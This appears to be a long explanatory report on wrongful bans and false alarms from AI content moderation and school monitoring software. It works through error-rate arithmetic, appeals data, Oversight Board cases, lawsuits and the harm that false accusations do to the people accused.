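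### From error rates to accusations

Suppose, as before, that a chatbot has 10 million conversations, of which 100 are dangerous. Speakers of one dialect have one million of the conversations, and everyone else has the other nine million. Dangerous conversations are equally rare in both groups, and the detector finds 90% of them in each. But it wrongly flags 3% of harmless conversations in the dialect, compared with 1% of harmless conversations among everyone else.

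The detector then raises about 30,000 false alarms about dialect speakers and 90,000 about everyone else. Dialect speakers account for 10% of conversations but 25% of false alarms. A flag on a dialect speaker is also weaker evidence, since about 0.03% of such flags are correct, compared with 0.09% for everyone else. The consequences of a flag depend on the reviewers.

| What the reviewers do | False flags left: dialect speakers | False flags left: everyone else | Dialect speakers' share |
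|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 30,000 | 90,000 | 25% |
| Clear 99% of false flags in both groups | 300 | 900 | 25% |
| Clear 97% for dialect speakers, 99% for others | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| Clear 99.7% for dialect speakers, 99% for others | 90 | 900 | 9% |

If the reviewers are equally careful with both groups, the threefold difference remains. If they misread the dialect in the same way the detector did, the two errors multiply, so a dialect speaker's harmless conversation is nine times as likely as another user's to lead to a ban, and dialect speakers receive half of the mistaken bans. Reviewers who know the dialect well can remove the difference.

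Telling reviewers which dialect a user probably speaks might help, as it did with the online workers in 2019. But Garg and colleagues warn that information about a writer's background may also bring out an annotator's prejudices. Hiring reviewers who speak the dialect avoids this problem, though a company would still have to send them the conversations in that dialect.

A threefold difference is plausible for offensiveness but may be too high for threats. If the real ratio were 1.3, as in Ghimire's average threat scores, dialect speakers would receive about 13% of the false alarms instead of 25%. A company could find its own ratio by having speakers of the dialect label a sample of harmless conversations and counting how many its detector flags. The sample would need to be large, because at a false positive rate of 1%, a thousand harmless conversations would produce only about ten false alarms,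 too few to distinguish a ratio of 1.3 from no difference.

The company could also raise the threshold for messages in the dialect until the false positive rates matched. It would then miss more real threats written in that dialect. People often threaten those close to them, so many of the targets would probably speak it too.

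## What appeals reveal about wrongful bans and removals

Most of what outsiders know about wrongful bans and removals comes from appeals, because only the company can test its detector on a sample of its own conversations. The usual measure is the overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that the company or an outside body reverses. This rate leaves out everyone who didn't appeal, and it depends on how accurately reviewers judge appeals.

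### Why the overturn rate isn't an error rate

Suppose a company bans 1,000,000 accounts. The owners of 40,000 (4%) appeal, and the company reverses 2,000 of those bans (5%). It has then admitted mistakes in 0.2% of all its bans.

If a company bans a million users and reverses 2,000 of the 40,000 bans that are appealed, it might quote 0.2% as its error rate, but that assumes that nobody else it banned was innocent. A critic might apply the 5% reversal rate among appeals to every ban and estimate 50,000 mistakes, but that assumes that people who didn't appeal were just as likely to be innocent as those who did. Both estimates also assume that the reviewers decided every appeal correctly.

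Innocent people may appeal more often than guilty ones because they have a better case, which would make the critic's figure too high. But many innocent people never appeal. Some open a new account, and others expect no answer or can't find the form. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* says banned users must log in with the banned account to reach its appeal form. Someone who lost an account over a violent joke may not want another stranger to read it. People accused of the most serious violations may be unable to appeal. Meta lets people appeal "unless there are extreme safety concerns," according to the violence and incitement page of its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*.

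A low overturn rate can mean that a company rarely makes mistakes, or that its reviewers reject nearly every appeal without reading it. Some reversals are also mistakes, because a dangerous person can write a convincing appeal.

Let w be the share of bans that are wrongful. Wrongly banned people appeal at a rate a and win a share s of their appeals. Correctly banned people appeal at a rate a′ and win a share s′. Then

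reversals / bans = w·a·s + (1 − w)·a′·s′

In the example, the left side is 0.2%. The number of appeals gives a second equation, w·a + (1 − w)·a′ = 4%. Two equations can't determine five unknowns, so very different error rates fit the same published numbers. The values in each row of this table give 40,000 appeals and 2,000 reversals.

| Wrongful bans | Wrongly banned people who appeal | Wrongly banned people restored | Correctly banned people restored | True error rate |
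|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 4,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 0.4% |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 10% |

The last row describes a pessimistic but not impossible case, in which nine in ten innocent people never appeal and reviewers wrongly reject four in five of those who do.

### What companies and the European Union publish

Anthropic publishes half-yearly counts of bans, appeals and reversals. The table combines the 2024 figures from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) with later ones, the newest from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

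| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals as a share of appeals | Reversals as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Between the last two periods, Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold and reversals rose almost 25-fold. The number of appeals per ban barely changed, but appeals were about three times as likely to succeed. Anthropic gives no explanation alongside the figures. Its bans may have become less accurate, or its reviewers more generous. One faulty rule could also have locked out tens of thousands of people who later got their accounts back.

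The totals show almost nothing about bans for violence. They cover every kind of violation, including using Claude from a country that Anthropic doesn't serve, and Anthropic doesn't break them down by reason. If one ban in 1,000 was for violence, those 11,400 bans would account for about 400 of the 398,000 appeals, at the average rate of appeal. The overall overturn rate would differ by only about 0.1 percentage points between reviewers granting all 400 and granting none.

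Meta publishes a more useful measure, enforcement precision, which is the share of all its removals that were correct, whether or not anyone appealed. In the third quarter of 2025 it was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so about one removed post in ten had broken no rule, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the end of June 2026. Wrongful removals can also rise suddenly. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a bug that more than doubled them for a very brief period in late 2025. Meta decides for itself which removals were correct, so the measure would miss any mistake that its checkers share with its moderators.

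Meta's enforcement precision figures cover all its rules together, but for violence and incitement it also reports how many posts people appealed and how many it restored. In the first quarter of 2023, it removed or put a warning screen over 12.4 million Facebook posts and 7.7 million Instagram posts for violence and incitement. It later restored about 315,000 (2.5%) and 96,000 (1.2%) of them, mostly after appeals. If one in ten of the original decisions was wrong, as in Meta's later figures for all policies, Meta corrected only about a quarter of its mistakes on Facebook and an eighth on Instagram. The comparison is rough because the years and policies differ, but it illustrates how far the number of restored posts could understate the number of errors.

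In the European Union, the Digital Services Act gives users a right to challenge platforms' decisions about their posts and accounts. Over two years, platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard added up the largest platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025 and found that the platforms had fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints. Neither total separates violence from nudity or fraud. Anthropic's lower overturn rate of 10.6% doesn't show that it makes fewer mistakes, because a company that rejected every appeal would have a rate of zero.

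Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles such disputes out of court, does report on violence separately. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026. Under violence and crime, the Centre disagreed with the platform in 12 of the 20 cases where the platform had removed a post, and in 138 of the 183 where it had left one up. These disputes therefore involved more than eleven times as many posts wrongly left up as wrongly removed.

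Users choose which decisions to dispute, so these aren't error rates either. People are more likely to take a case to an outside body if they think the platform was plainly wrong, and organisations as well as individuals can ask for a post to come down. With only twenty cases, the true share of wrongful removals could be anywhere from about 39% to 78%, even if the cases were a random sample.

Most of the Centre's decisions don't show whether the platform was right, because in 7,378 of some 10,300 cases the platform didn't hand over the content and the Centre decided for the user by default. Users won 88% of all cases but only 59% of those in which the Centre had examined the content. Suspended users fared worst. The Centre received more than 5,000 eligible complaints about suspensions but could review fewer than 150, and it overturned 35% of those. Platforms sometimes said they couldn't find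 the offending post, and sometimes sent the text of the user's profile instead.

The Centre upheld TikTok's suspension of a user in the Netherlands who had praised throwing a brick into someone's apartment. The Centre decides only whether a platform followed its own rules, not whether a user is dangerous.

### Violent language in political posts

The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation, can overrule the company on individual posts. Several of its cases concern people who used violent words figuratively.

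On November 24, 2022, a Facebook user in Peru wrote that "we" would hang President Pedro Castillo, and compared this to the execution of the Italian dictator Benito Mussolini. The post explained that the hanging was a metaphor for Congress suspending Castillo from office, not a threat. The impeachment proceedings made this explanation believable, but Meta removed the post as a threat. Congress impeached Castillo about two weeks after the post.

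In the Oversight Board's *Metaphorical statement against the president of Peru*, Meta reversed its removal of a post only when the Board raised the case. Meta (2023) admitted the error, restored the post and said it would give no further updates on the case. The Board warned that inconsistent treatment of political metaphors could deter people from writing about politicians, and it wanted moderation to take account of irony, satire and rhetoric. It also cited its earlier advice that Meta should let users say in an appeal that an exception covers their post, and should publish criteria for when people may use threatening words about heads of state.

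Several reviewers failed to correct the mistake when three American posts about abortion were wrongly removed in March 2023. One, in a Facebook group opposed to abortion, summed up its opponents' reasoning as "So we'll just kill you instead." The other two mocked South Carolina lawmakers who had proposed the death penalty for people who have abortions. One described them as "so pro-life we'll kill you dead if you get an abortion."

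A classifier flagged all three posts with limited confidence and sent them to human reviewers. Six of the seven reviewers found a death threat. The other cleared one of the posts on appeal. One reviewer had been enough to remove that post, but Meta generally requires two reviews to reverse a removal, and the next reviewer again found a threat.

In *United States posts discussing abortion* (2023), the Oversight Board found none of the posts ambiguous. Each writer had attributed the words "we will kill you" to an opponent to condemn the opponent's position. The Board suggested that the reviewers, who were based in Asia and the Pacific, might have missed the political context. Meta also had no specific guidance for them on abortion posts. The company attributed the mistakes to human error but couldn't say why the reviewers had erred, because it doesn't ask them to record their reasons.

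These posts reached the Board because reviewers had misjudged them, so six wrong answers out of seven isn't the reviewers' usual error rate. Among millions of posts, two reviewers will both misjudge a few by chance, so Meta could be right that such cases are rare. The Board said it lacked the data to tell. It asked Meta for the data the company uses to check its own accuracy, suggesting, for example, 500 posts each from Facebook and Instagram.

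If Meta drew 500 posts at random from its removals and careful readers found 50 mistakes, it could estimate the true error rate at between about 8% and 13%. Hundreds of thousands of appeals can't narrow it down that far, because the people who appeal aren't a random sample.

Meta's *Abortion Content Bundle* (2023) records that the company restored the posts and agreed to carry out the recommendation "in part." Meta promised the Board access to a searchable library of public posts by the end of 2023, and said it would consider sharing more enforcement data in 2024. But a library of posts that are still online can't show which removals were wrong. By the time of the decision, Meta had made a more practical change to avoid deleting posts in which people jokingly threaten their friends. It sampled posts that its hostile-speech classifier had deleted automatically, and tested no longer deleting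 the types that caused the most mistakes.

The Board didn't ask Meta to allow more violent language in general, which it thought could be disastrous for the targets of real threats, who in the abortion debate include doctors and judges. Its other decisions also depend on context. It restored a poem about the war in Ukraine that contained the words "kill the fascist," but upheld the removal of a post urging Ethiopia's army to turn its gun on "the fascist" while violence there was escalating.

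Meta also makes the opposite mistake of leaving up content it should remove. ICNL (2025), a legal organisation that advised the Oversight Board on one such case, reports that in May 2025 the Board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a picture of a Peruvian human rights defender with her face covered in blood, which the Board considered a veiled threat.

On June 4, 2026, the Oversight Board decided its first case about a banned account, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures*. It supported Meta's permanent ban of an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers who had twice posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. Meta had reviewed those posts only after the journalist complained through people she knew at the company.

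More than 750 public comments on the case met the Board's terms. They came largely from banned users who didn't understand Meta's reason or thought it was wrong, and many said they had been unable to appeal. The commenters were self-selected, and the Board didn't check their stories. But overturn rates exclude people who can't appeal, including any who were wrongly banned. The Board has no power to hear their appeals either. It advised companies to let users explain their appeals in writing and to prioritise human review of borderline cases.

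### OpenAI's mistaken suspensions in June 2026

Companies also discover wrongful bans without deciding individual appeals. OpenAI wrote on its status page that an unspecified "issue" had caused "some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended," and that it was restoring them. It did not say how many accounts were affected, and nothing in the statement suggests that it had accused these users of violence.

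An incident affecting access to some OpenAI accounts began on June 5, 2026, and ended the next morning, almost 17 hours later, according to the copy of OpenAI's updates in Pingoru's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026). At 20:53 UTC, OpenAI wrote that everyone affected should have received an email, but 26 minutes later it reported finding more affected users. OpenAI appears to have restored these accounts together, so a count of successful appeals might leave them out.

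Two posts on OpenAI's forum describe appeals that went badly, though neither account has been independently confirmed. In *Account Suspension Appeal*, a computer science student writing as Kanon0917 reports being banned during the June incident and emailing OpenAI for days without a reply. The student says the ban came at 17:53 UTC on June 5, more than an hour and a half after OpenAI first declared its services recovered, so the incident may not have caused it.

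In *False-Positive Deactivation & Instant Appeal Auto-Rejection Bug*, the other user, an author called seeyoshirun, says that OpenAI rejected an appeal after 16 minutes. The accusation concerned child sexual abuse material, not violence, and the author says the fiction involved only adults. A person could read a flagged passage in 16 minutes, though hardly months of drafts, so the speed doesn't prove the author's belief that software made the decision. OpenAI staff moved both complaints to private support cases, and their outcomes aren't public.

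### A ban that OpenAI reversed

In April 2026 a San Francisco woman sued OpenAI under the name Jane Doe over an account it had banned and then restored. Her complaint, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), alleges that OpenAI deactivated her former boyfriend's account on August 28, 2025, for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. According to the complaint, he appealed immediately, and later that day OpenAI replied that it had carefully reviewed the account and would consider no further appeals. The complaint alleges that the next day OpenAI restored his access and apologised, telling him it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account.

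Doe alleges that the man used ChatGPT to write false psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues. In November she reported him to OpenAI as her stalker. OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but, she says, never followed up. He then left her threatening voicemails and texted her, "Who is going to kill you?" Police arrested him in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon.

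The complaint argues that the arrest confirmed the original ban was justified. The evidence for this is thin, partly because Doe doesn't have the man's chat logs. The complaint says that a member of OpenAI's safety staff restored the account even though it contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion." But that title comes from a screenshot the man sent Doe around September 25, almost four weeks after the restoration, so the conversation may not have existed when the employee looked at the account.

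The weapons flag could have been a false alarm, even though the man was dangerous. He believed he had found a cure for sleep apnea, and his files had titles about suffocation, airways and aerosols, which a classifier might mistake for an interest in chemical weapons. This is a guess, since OpenAI hasn't made public what its software flagged. If it is right, the employee was correct to withdraw the accusation but could still have missed the stalking. An appeal usually tests the stated reason for a ban, so it can clear someone who is dangerous in another way.

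Doe has a better case about what OpenAI did afterwards. Within days of getting his account back, the man emailed the company a link to one of the reports, which gave her full name. He also complained that OpenAI had "accused" him of mass casualty weapons activity and demanded credit as compensation. Doe contends in her complaint that the apology emboldened him. By mid-November OpenAI also had Doe's own report, so it had reasons to look at the account again whether or not the weapons flag had been right.

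This ban would appear in a count of overturned bans as a mistake that OpenAI corrected, but if Doe is right, OpenAI was wrong to restore the account. OpenAI said in its public response that it had continued to strengthen ChatGPT's replies in sensitive moments, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*.

On April 13 a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man off ChatGPT until at least May 6. OpenAI objected that such an order, unlike a company's own ban, raises questions about his right to free speech. Freiberger's *A Judge Cut One Man Off From ChatGPT* criticises the judge for granting the order without addressing that argument or hearing from the man.

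## What happens to people who are wrongly accused

A false alarm that reaches a school or the police can lead to an arrest, a search or a suspension. The fullest public record of such cases comes from American schools, where thousands of districts use software that scans what pupils write on school accounts and devices for signs that they might hurt themselves or others. Journalists have counted the false alarms in one district.

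### A night in custody over a joke

In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee was chatting with friends through her school email account when they teased her about her tan and called her Mexican, which she isn't. When one of them asked what she was doing on Thursday, she wrote, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's." Her school, Fairview Middle School, monitored pupils' accounts with software from Gaggle, which flagged the message. Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, reported for the Associated Press that the girl was arrested before the morning was over.

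According to her parents' lawsuit, she was interrogated and strip-searched, and they could not speak to her until the next day. She spent the night in a cell. "I thought you hated me," she later told her mother. A court ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school, and a psychological evaluation. Her mother called the comments "wrong" and "stupid" but said the context showed they weren't a threat.

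There was some reason to flag the message, which names a group of victims and a day. But the messages just before it make it obvious that the girl was joking. The full transcript, which KTVZ says her mother obtained later, shows the other girls teasing her about her complexion.

School officials might have dismissed the flag if they had thought they were allowed to. A 2023 Tennessee law requires schools to tell the police immediately about any threat of mass violence against a school. The school board argued in court that the law required officials to suspend the girl and call the police whether or not the threat was serious. If that were right, human review at the school could not keep any false alarms from reaching the police.

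A federal judge, Aleta Trauger, rejected this reading in November 2024, saying that it "leads to absurdity." ProPublica reports that she asked what the school would have done if the girl had threatened to fly to the moon and shoot people with a space laser. She wrote that officials should take into account how implausible a threat is when they assess it. Trauger found it plausible that the board had violated the girl's right to due process by suspending her. The ruling let the lawsuit continue but did not decide it.

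Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told Lurye that the product is meant to find early warning signs before a problem becomes a police matter, and that the school had not used it that way. He wished the school had treated the joke as "a teachable moment." Gaggle did not arrest anyone, but a company that sells alerts to schools in a state with such a law can foresee that some alerts will go straight to the police.

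Schools can make the same mistake without software. An autistic 11-year-old in Chattanooga answered "yes" when he overheard one pupil ask another about shooting up the school. Other pupils reported him, and a sheriff's deputy found and arrested him hours later. The school paid his family $100,000 to settle a lawsuit, ProPublica reports. In the same county, officers handcuffed a 13-year-old with an intellectual disability who had said the school would blow up if his teacher looked in his backpack. She found a stuffed animal inside. A 10-year-old elsewhere in East Tennessee lost a year of school for allegedly pointing a finger gun, according to WPLN News.

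Monitoring software didn't cause these cases, so removing it would not have prevented them. But it does show adults remarks they would not otherwise have seen. The girl at Fairview was joking with friends, who had no reason to report her.

Courts don't always side with the pupil. *Federal Appeals Court Upholds 8th Grader's Expulsion Over Gun Comments in Class* (Walsh, 2025) describes a December 2025 ruling that upheld a Michigan school's temporary expulsion of an eighth grader. Only days after a mass shooting had killed people at a high school in the area, he had allegedly talked of bringing in a gun himself. The court also found that the superintendent and two police officers had not violated the boy's rights by questioning and searching him. No software was involved here either, but the ruling suggests that schools have considerable freedom to act on a remark when they have a recent reason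 to be afraid.

### The alerts in Lawrence, Kansas

Gaggle sent the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, according to an Associated Press analysis of records it obtained through a public records request. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework.

If the officials were right, the alerts had a precision of a little over one-third. That is much higher than the 0.09% in the earlier example of 10 million chatbot conversations, but the two figures measure different things. Gaggle also looks for self-harm, drugs and nudity, which are far more common among teenagers than planned attacks, and its staff dismiss most flags before the school hears about them. The published analysis doesn't give a separate figure for violence alerts, and false alarms could easily make up a larger share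 of them.

Most nonissues probably ended when an official closed the alert, so they were false alarms rather than false accusations, but some went further. Pupils in a photography class had to explain themselves in the principal's office because the software had flagged their pictures as possible nudity. It had also deleted the pictures from their school accounts. Pupils who had kept copies could show that the alarm was false, but anyone without a copy would have had no evidence. Another student, Natasha Torkzaban, said the software flagged her when she edited a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health."

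The district said it later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts. Officials also credited the software with finding dozens of cases where suicide or violence seemed imminent. At a July 2024 meeting, school board member Anne Costello defended the monitoring as a trade "for the greater good."

Torkzaban and eight other current and former students sued the district in August 2025, arguing that the monitoring violated their rights to free speech and freedom from unreasonable searches. The district replied that it had stopped using Gaggle. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district ceases its use of student-monitoring software Gaggle*, the district's $162,000 contract, signed in 2023, had run out that summer. But the district had moved to a similar service, ManagedMethods, without announcing the change.

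Judge Kathryn Vratil ruled in April 2026 that changing suppliers did not end the case, according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs*. She removed the school board and two administrators as defendants. She also dismissed the claims of students who had graduated, because the district no longer monitors them, so a student can lose a claim by graduating before the trial.

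In the summer, Vratil ordered the district to pay more than $113,000 of the students' legal fees (Schneider, 2026, *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*). The order punished the district for withholding public records for months and did not address whether the monitoring was lawful. A jury is due to hear the main case in January 2027.

Lawrence is only one district, but Gaggle's national figures show how widely similar errors could occur. The numbers in the table are for the 2024–25 school year and come from Gaggle's *2025 Student Safety Report* (2025).

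| Stage | Number | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Items the software scanned | 6.9 billion | |
| Items that staff reviewed | 8.7 million | 0.13% |
| Incidents sent to school districts | 482,203 | 5.5% |
| Incidents urgent enough for a phone call | 26,855 | 5.6% |

The share in the third row is approximate because one incident can include several items. Even so, Gaggle's reviewers seem to dismiss more than 90% of flags. If almost two-thirds of the remaining incidents were nonissues in every district, as in Lawrence, schools would have received about 300,000 needless alerts in a year. The real number could be much lower or higher, because districts choose different settings and define issues differently.

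Some services do worse, by their customers' estimates. Rainforest Journalism Fund quotes a customer of Social Sentinel, a service that scanned social media. The customer estimated that 90% of its alerts were false positives and could name only "a couple of situations" in a year that the service had found first. The chief executive of Navigate360, the company behind the service, said that it errs on the side of caution and had helped stop students from harming themselves or others. Both gave impressions rather than published counts.

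Many suppliers don't say that a person checks the flags. O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss (2025), in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, examined the websites of 14 companies that monitor pupils. Only six reported having a team of human reviewers, and 12 reported monitoring pupils around the clock, including outside school. Two offered to respond to crises themselves and could contact the police at their own discretion. If a school buys such a service, the police could visit a pupil before any teacher who knows them has read the flagged message.

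### What an alert reveals

An alert can harm a student even when nobody accuses them of anything. In an investigation carried by Newsday, The Seattle Times and the Associated Press reported that Gaggle kept screenshots of the writing behind each alert, and that officials in Vancouver, Washington, accidentally gave reporters links to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents, none protected by a password. Some students had written about attempting suicide, and at least six may have been outed to school officials because they had written about being gay or transgender, or about gender dysphoria.

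Gaggle has since required a login to see screenshots after 72 hours. It says the links have to stay open until then because school staff often receive alerts on their phones late at night. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate said that a self-harm alert had led to a student being outed to their family. The school board there dropped the software, deciding that it was not worth the damage to students' relationships with adults.

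A student whose secret is revealed this way may have needed help, so the alert could have been correct. But a false alert reveals the secret to the same people, and harms the student without any benefit.

### The lives that schools say were saved

Gaggle says it helped save 1,088 students' lives in 2024–25. If that number were even roughly right, many people would accept a large number of needless alerts in exchange. The company explained in a blog post (Railton, 2021, in *Suicide & Self-Harm*) that it counts a life as saved when a district tells Gaggle so, when the student had written "a clear and definitive plan," or both.

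Neither condition establishes that the student would have died. Someone with a clear plan is in danger and needs help, but many people who plan suicide never attempt it, and many who attempt it survive.

For 2020–21, Gaggle claimed to have saved 1,408 lives among 5.2 million students, or about 27 per 100,000. The yearly suicide rate among Americans aged 15 to 19 is about 11 per 100,000, and it is much lower among younger children. If all 1,408 would otherwise have died that year, Gaggle's students would have been more than twice as likely to die by suicide as older teenagers in general. Most of them probably would have lived without the alerts, although the alerts may have spared some an attempt or months of misery. EFF, a digital rights group that campaigns against such monitoring, calls the company's measures "shaky."

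Individual cases are more persuasive than the total. Susan Enfield, superintendent of a district in Washington state, described an alert about a seven-year-old who had talked about self-harm. She said her district had saved students' lives, but of this child she said only, "who knows what might have happened?" In a letter to US senators, Gaggle (2021) quoted a student who wrote that a girl had hidden something in a bus seat, planned to "do something" to another pupil, and said not to worry if they found a dead body. Any school would want to see that message, and it might well take a human reader to understand it.

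No independent study has shown that the software measurably reduces suicide or violence, according to the Seattle Times and Associated Press investigation. It cites a 2023 report by RAND, a research organisation, which found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. According to K-12 Dive, RAND's researchers thought monitoring could be one useful way to prevent suicide, though people they interviewed worried about the lack of research on accuracy. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote the report, said more alerts won't improve suicide prevention in a school that has too few counsellors to respond to them.

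### Police visits and forced hospital stays

In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. They were made under the Baker Act, a state law that lets the authorities detain people for a mental health evaluation if they may harm themselves or others. Many of these children may have been in real danger, and the district gave no comment. But Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that a very large number of children who go through an involuntary examination remember it as traumatic and damaging. A child who was only quoting a song would get no benefit from the stay to offset that harm.

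In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prediction* (2019), the legal scholar Mason Marks examined systems such as Facebook's, which scanned posts for signs of suicide risk and could lead the company to ask the police to check on a user. He warned that such a visit can end in forced hospitalisation or a violent encounter with officers. His legal analysis did not measure how often either happens, and nobody else seems to have measured it for school software. RAND researchers wrote in Time that studies had not documented how the police respond to alerts, or whether flagged students receive care or have a violent encounter.

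Officers who believe that someone is armed are more likely to arrive ready to shoot. A clear example involves a hoax call rather than software. In December 2017 a man in Los Angeles phoned the police in Wichita, Kansas, and claimed that he had shot his father and was holding relatives at gunpoint. Officers surrounded the address he gave, and one of them shot and killed Andrew Finch, a 28-year-old who had come to the door and knew nothing about the call.

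A company's report of a chat about guns or bombs may also lead officers to expect an armed suspect. In the South Korean case, a tactical unit stood by. Deaths on such police visits are surely rare, but no one can estimate the rate without knowing how many visits companies' reports have caused.

The police can also arrive before anyone has time to find out what the writer meant. Shahar Pasch, a Florida lawyer, represented a girl who had joked about school shootings in a private Snapchat story. Snapchat's software detected the joke, the company told the FBI, and officers arrested the girl at school within hours. A pupil at a school in West Palm Beach told Lurye that two students had typed something threatening about a teacher and deleted it, and that "they were taken away like five minutes later." A response that fast could save the teacher's life if the threat were real, but it leaves very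 little time to ask the students' friends, parents or teachers whether it was.

### Two fathers and Google

The best-documented cases of an accusation persisting after it was corrected involve images of child sexual abuse rather than violence. US law requires companies to report such images when they find them, whereas companies can choose whether to refer a user for violence. The stigma is probably worse too. But companies use a similar procedure of software flags, human review and bans in both kinds of case.

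*A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (The New York Times, 2022) describes a San Francisco father it calls Mark. In February 2021, he photographed his son's swollen penis to track the problem. His wife then called a nurse, who asked for pictures before a video appointment. The doctor prescribed antibiotics, and the boy recovered. Mark's phone had automatically copied the photos to Google's servers, where software flagged them. Google disabled his account two days after he took the photos.

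Mark lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and photos, including pictures of his son's first years. His phone plan was with Google, so he also lost his number. Without that number or his email address, he couldn't receive the security codes for his other accounts. He appealed and explained the infection, but Google refused to restore the account and gave no further reason.

Meanwhile, the San Francisco police had obtained warrants for everything in Mark's Google account, including his searches, messages and location history. The investigator concluded that "no crime occurred." He tried to contact Mark, but the phone number and email address no longer worked. Mark learned of the investigation only in December, when a letter arrived. He appealed to Google again with the police report, but the company still refused.

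A second father, in Houston, had almost the same experience that month. He had photographed his son's infection for a paediatrician. The police cleared him quickly once he showed them his messages with the doctor, but he didn't get his account back either. He was buying a house at the time, and his mortgage broker became suspicious when he suddenly changed his email address.

Google stood by both decisions. Its head of child safety operations said that reviewers had seen no rash or redness in Mark's photos. They had also found a video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark didn't remember the video but thought he had probably filmed his wife and son one morning. Kashmir Hill, the Times reporter, saw his photos and found Google's decision to flag them understandable. Google's refusal to restore the account is harder to defend, since the police had by then looked at everything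 in it and found no crime. Google could reasonably apply stricter rules than the criminal law, but a rule strict enough to cover photos of a child's infection will catch many innocent parents.

The users found it easier to convince the police than the company. An officer can phone a suspect, ask for the doctor's messages and close the case. A company that relies on a form and a short reply has fewer ways to learn that it was wrong, and it loses little by not finding out.

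### Meta's mistaken bans in 2025

Many Instagram and Facebook users said in 2025 that Meta had wrongly banned them, often over alleged breaches of its rules on child sexual exploitation. These cases, too, involve an offence other than violence. More than 500 people contacted the BBC about bans, according to the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*. One was a former teacher from London, whom the BBC calls Ryan.

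Instagram banned Ryan in May. He spent a month appealing, and in June a human moderator apparently checked his account and decided he had broken the rules. At the end of July Instagram restored the account and told him, "We're sorry we've got this wrong." Hours after the BBC asked Meta about the case, the company banned him again, this time from Facebook as well. He got his Facebook account back two days later, but not his Instagram account. Ryan said he felt isolated and feared that the police would knock on his door.

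His fear was reasonable, because Meta, like Google, has to report child abuse images. Even a user who gets an apology can't tell from it whether the company has already sent a report to someone else, or whether a later check will trigger the same ban.

A ban can also cut people off from support. Duncan Edmonstone, who has stage four lung cancer, lost access for 12 days to Facebook groups where patients advise one another about treatment. Meta had accused him of breaking its cybersecurity rules. Losing the groups would have hurt him as much if the accusation had been violence or spam.

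Meta acknowledged an error affecting Facebook Groups but denied a wider problem. It often reversed bans when the BBC raised them, which suggests that many of those bans were mistakes but doesn't show how common mistakes were overall. The BBC heard from people who chose to contact it, and some of them may have broken the rules. In July Meta said it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and images relating to children, so even several thousand mistakes could be a small share of its bans.

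### Lasting psychological effects

Two years after her arrest, the Tennessee girl was doing better but was still "terrified" of running into one of the officers who had arrested her, her mother said. Research on other wrongly accused people suggests that such effects are common. *Psychological impact of being wrongfully accused of criminal offences* (Brooks and Greenberg, 2020) reviewed 20 papers. People described losing their sense of who they were, suffering stigma and poor health, and having trouble with money, work and relationships. Some had traumatic experiences in custody. The effects often continued after the authorities had cleared the accused.

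Many of those people had gone to prison, so the review can't show how much harm an accusation does by itself. The British Post Office scandal offers better evidence. Faulty accounting software made it look as if money was missing from branches, and the Post Office believed the software over the people who ran them. *The psychological impact of the Post Office Scandal* (Young, 2024) reports that an estimated 705 branch managers were wrongly prosecuted and thousands more were accused and investigated but not prosecuted. *The Post Office Scandal in the United Kingdom* surveyed 101 victims, including people who had not been convicted, and most reported clinically significant symptoms.

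Carolyn Hoyle and colleagues at Oxford interviewed 30 people, mostly teachers, who had been accused of abuse. Fourteen were never charged and 15 were acquitted, according to The Justice Gap, and the other had a conviction overturned. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Impact of Being Wrongly Accused* reports lasting harm from wrongful allegations. The interviewees suffered even though all but one of them had avoided a wrongful conviction.

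Both groups were probably hurt more than the average wrongly accused person, since people badly hurt by an accusation have more reason to take part in a study about it. They also faced accusations of theft or abuse from an employer or someone they knew, often for months or years. A novelist who loses a ChatGPT account for a week over a stabbing scene might only be annoyed. The studies are a better guide to the effects of an arrest or a long investigation than of a ban that the company soon reverses.

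### Why nobody knows how many people this happens to

There is no public count of the harmless people AI companies have reported to the police. OpenAI's total for one quarter of 2026 doesn't show what the police found.

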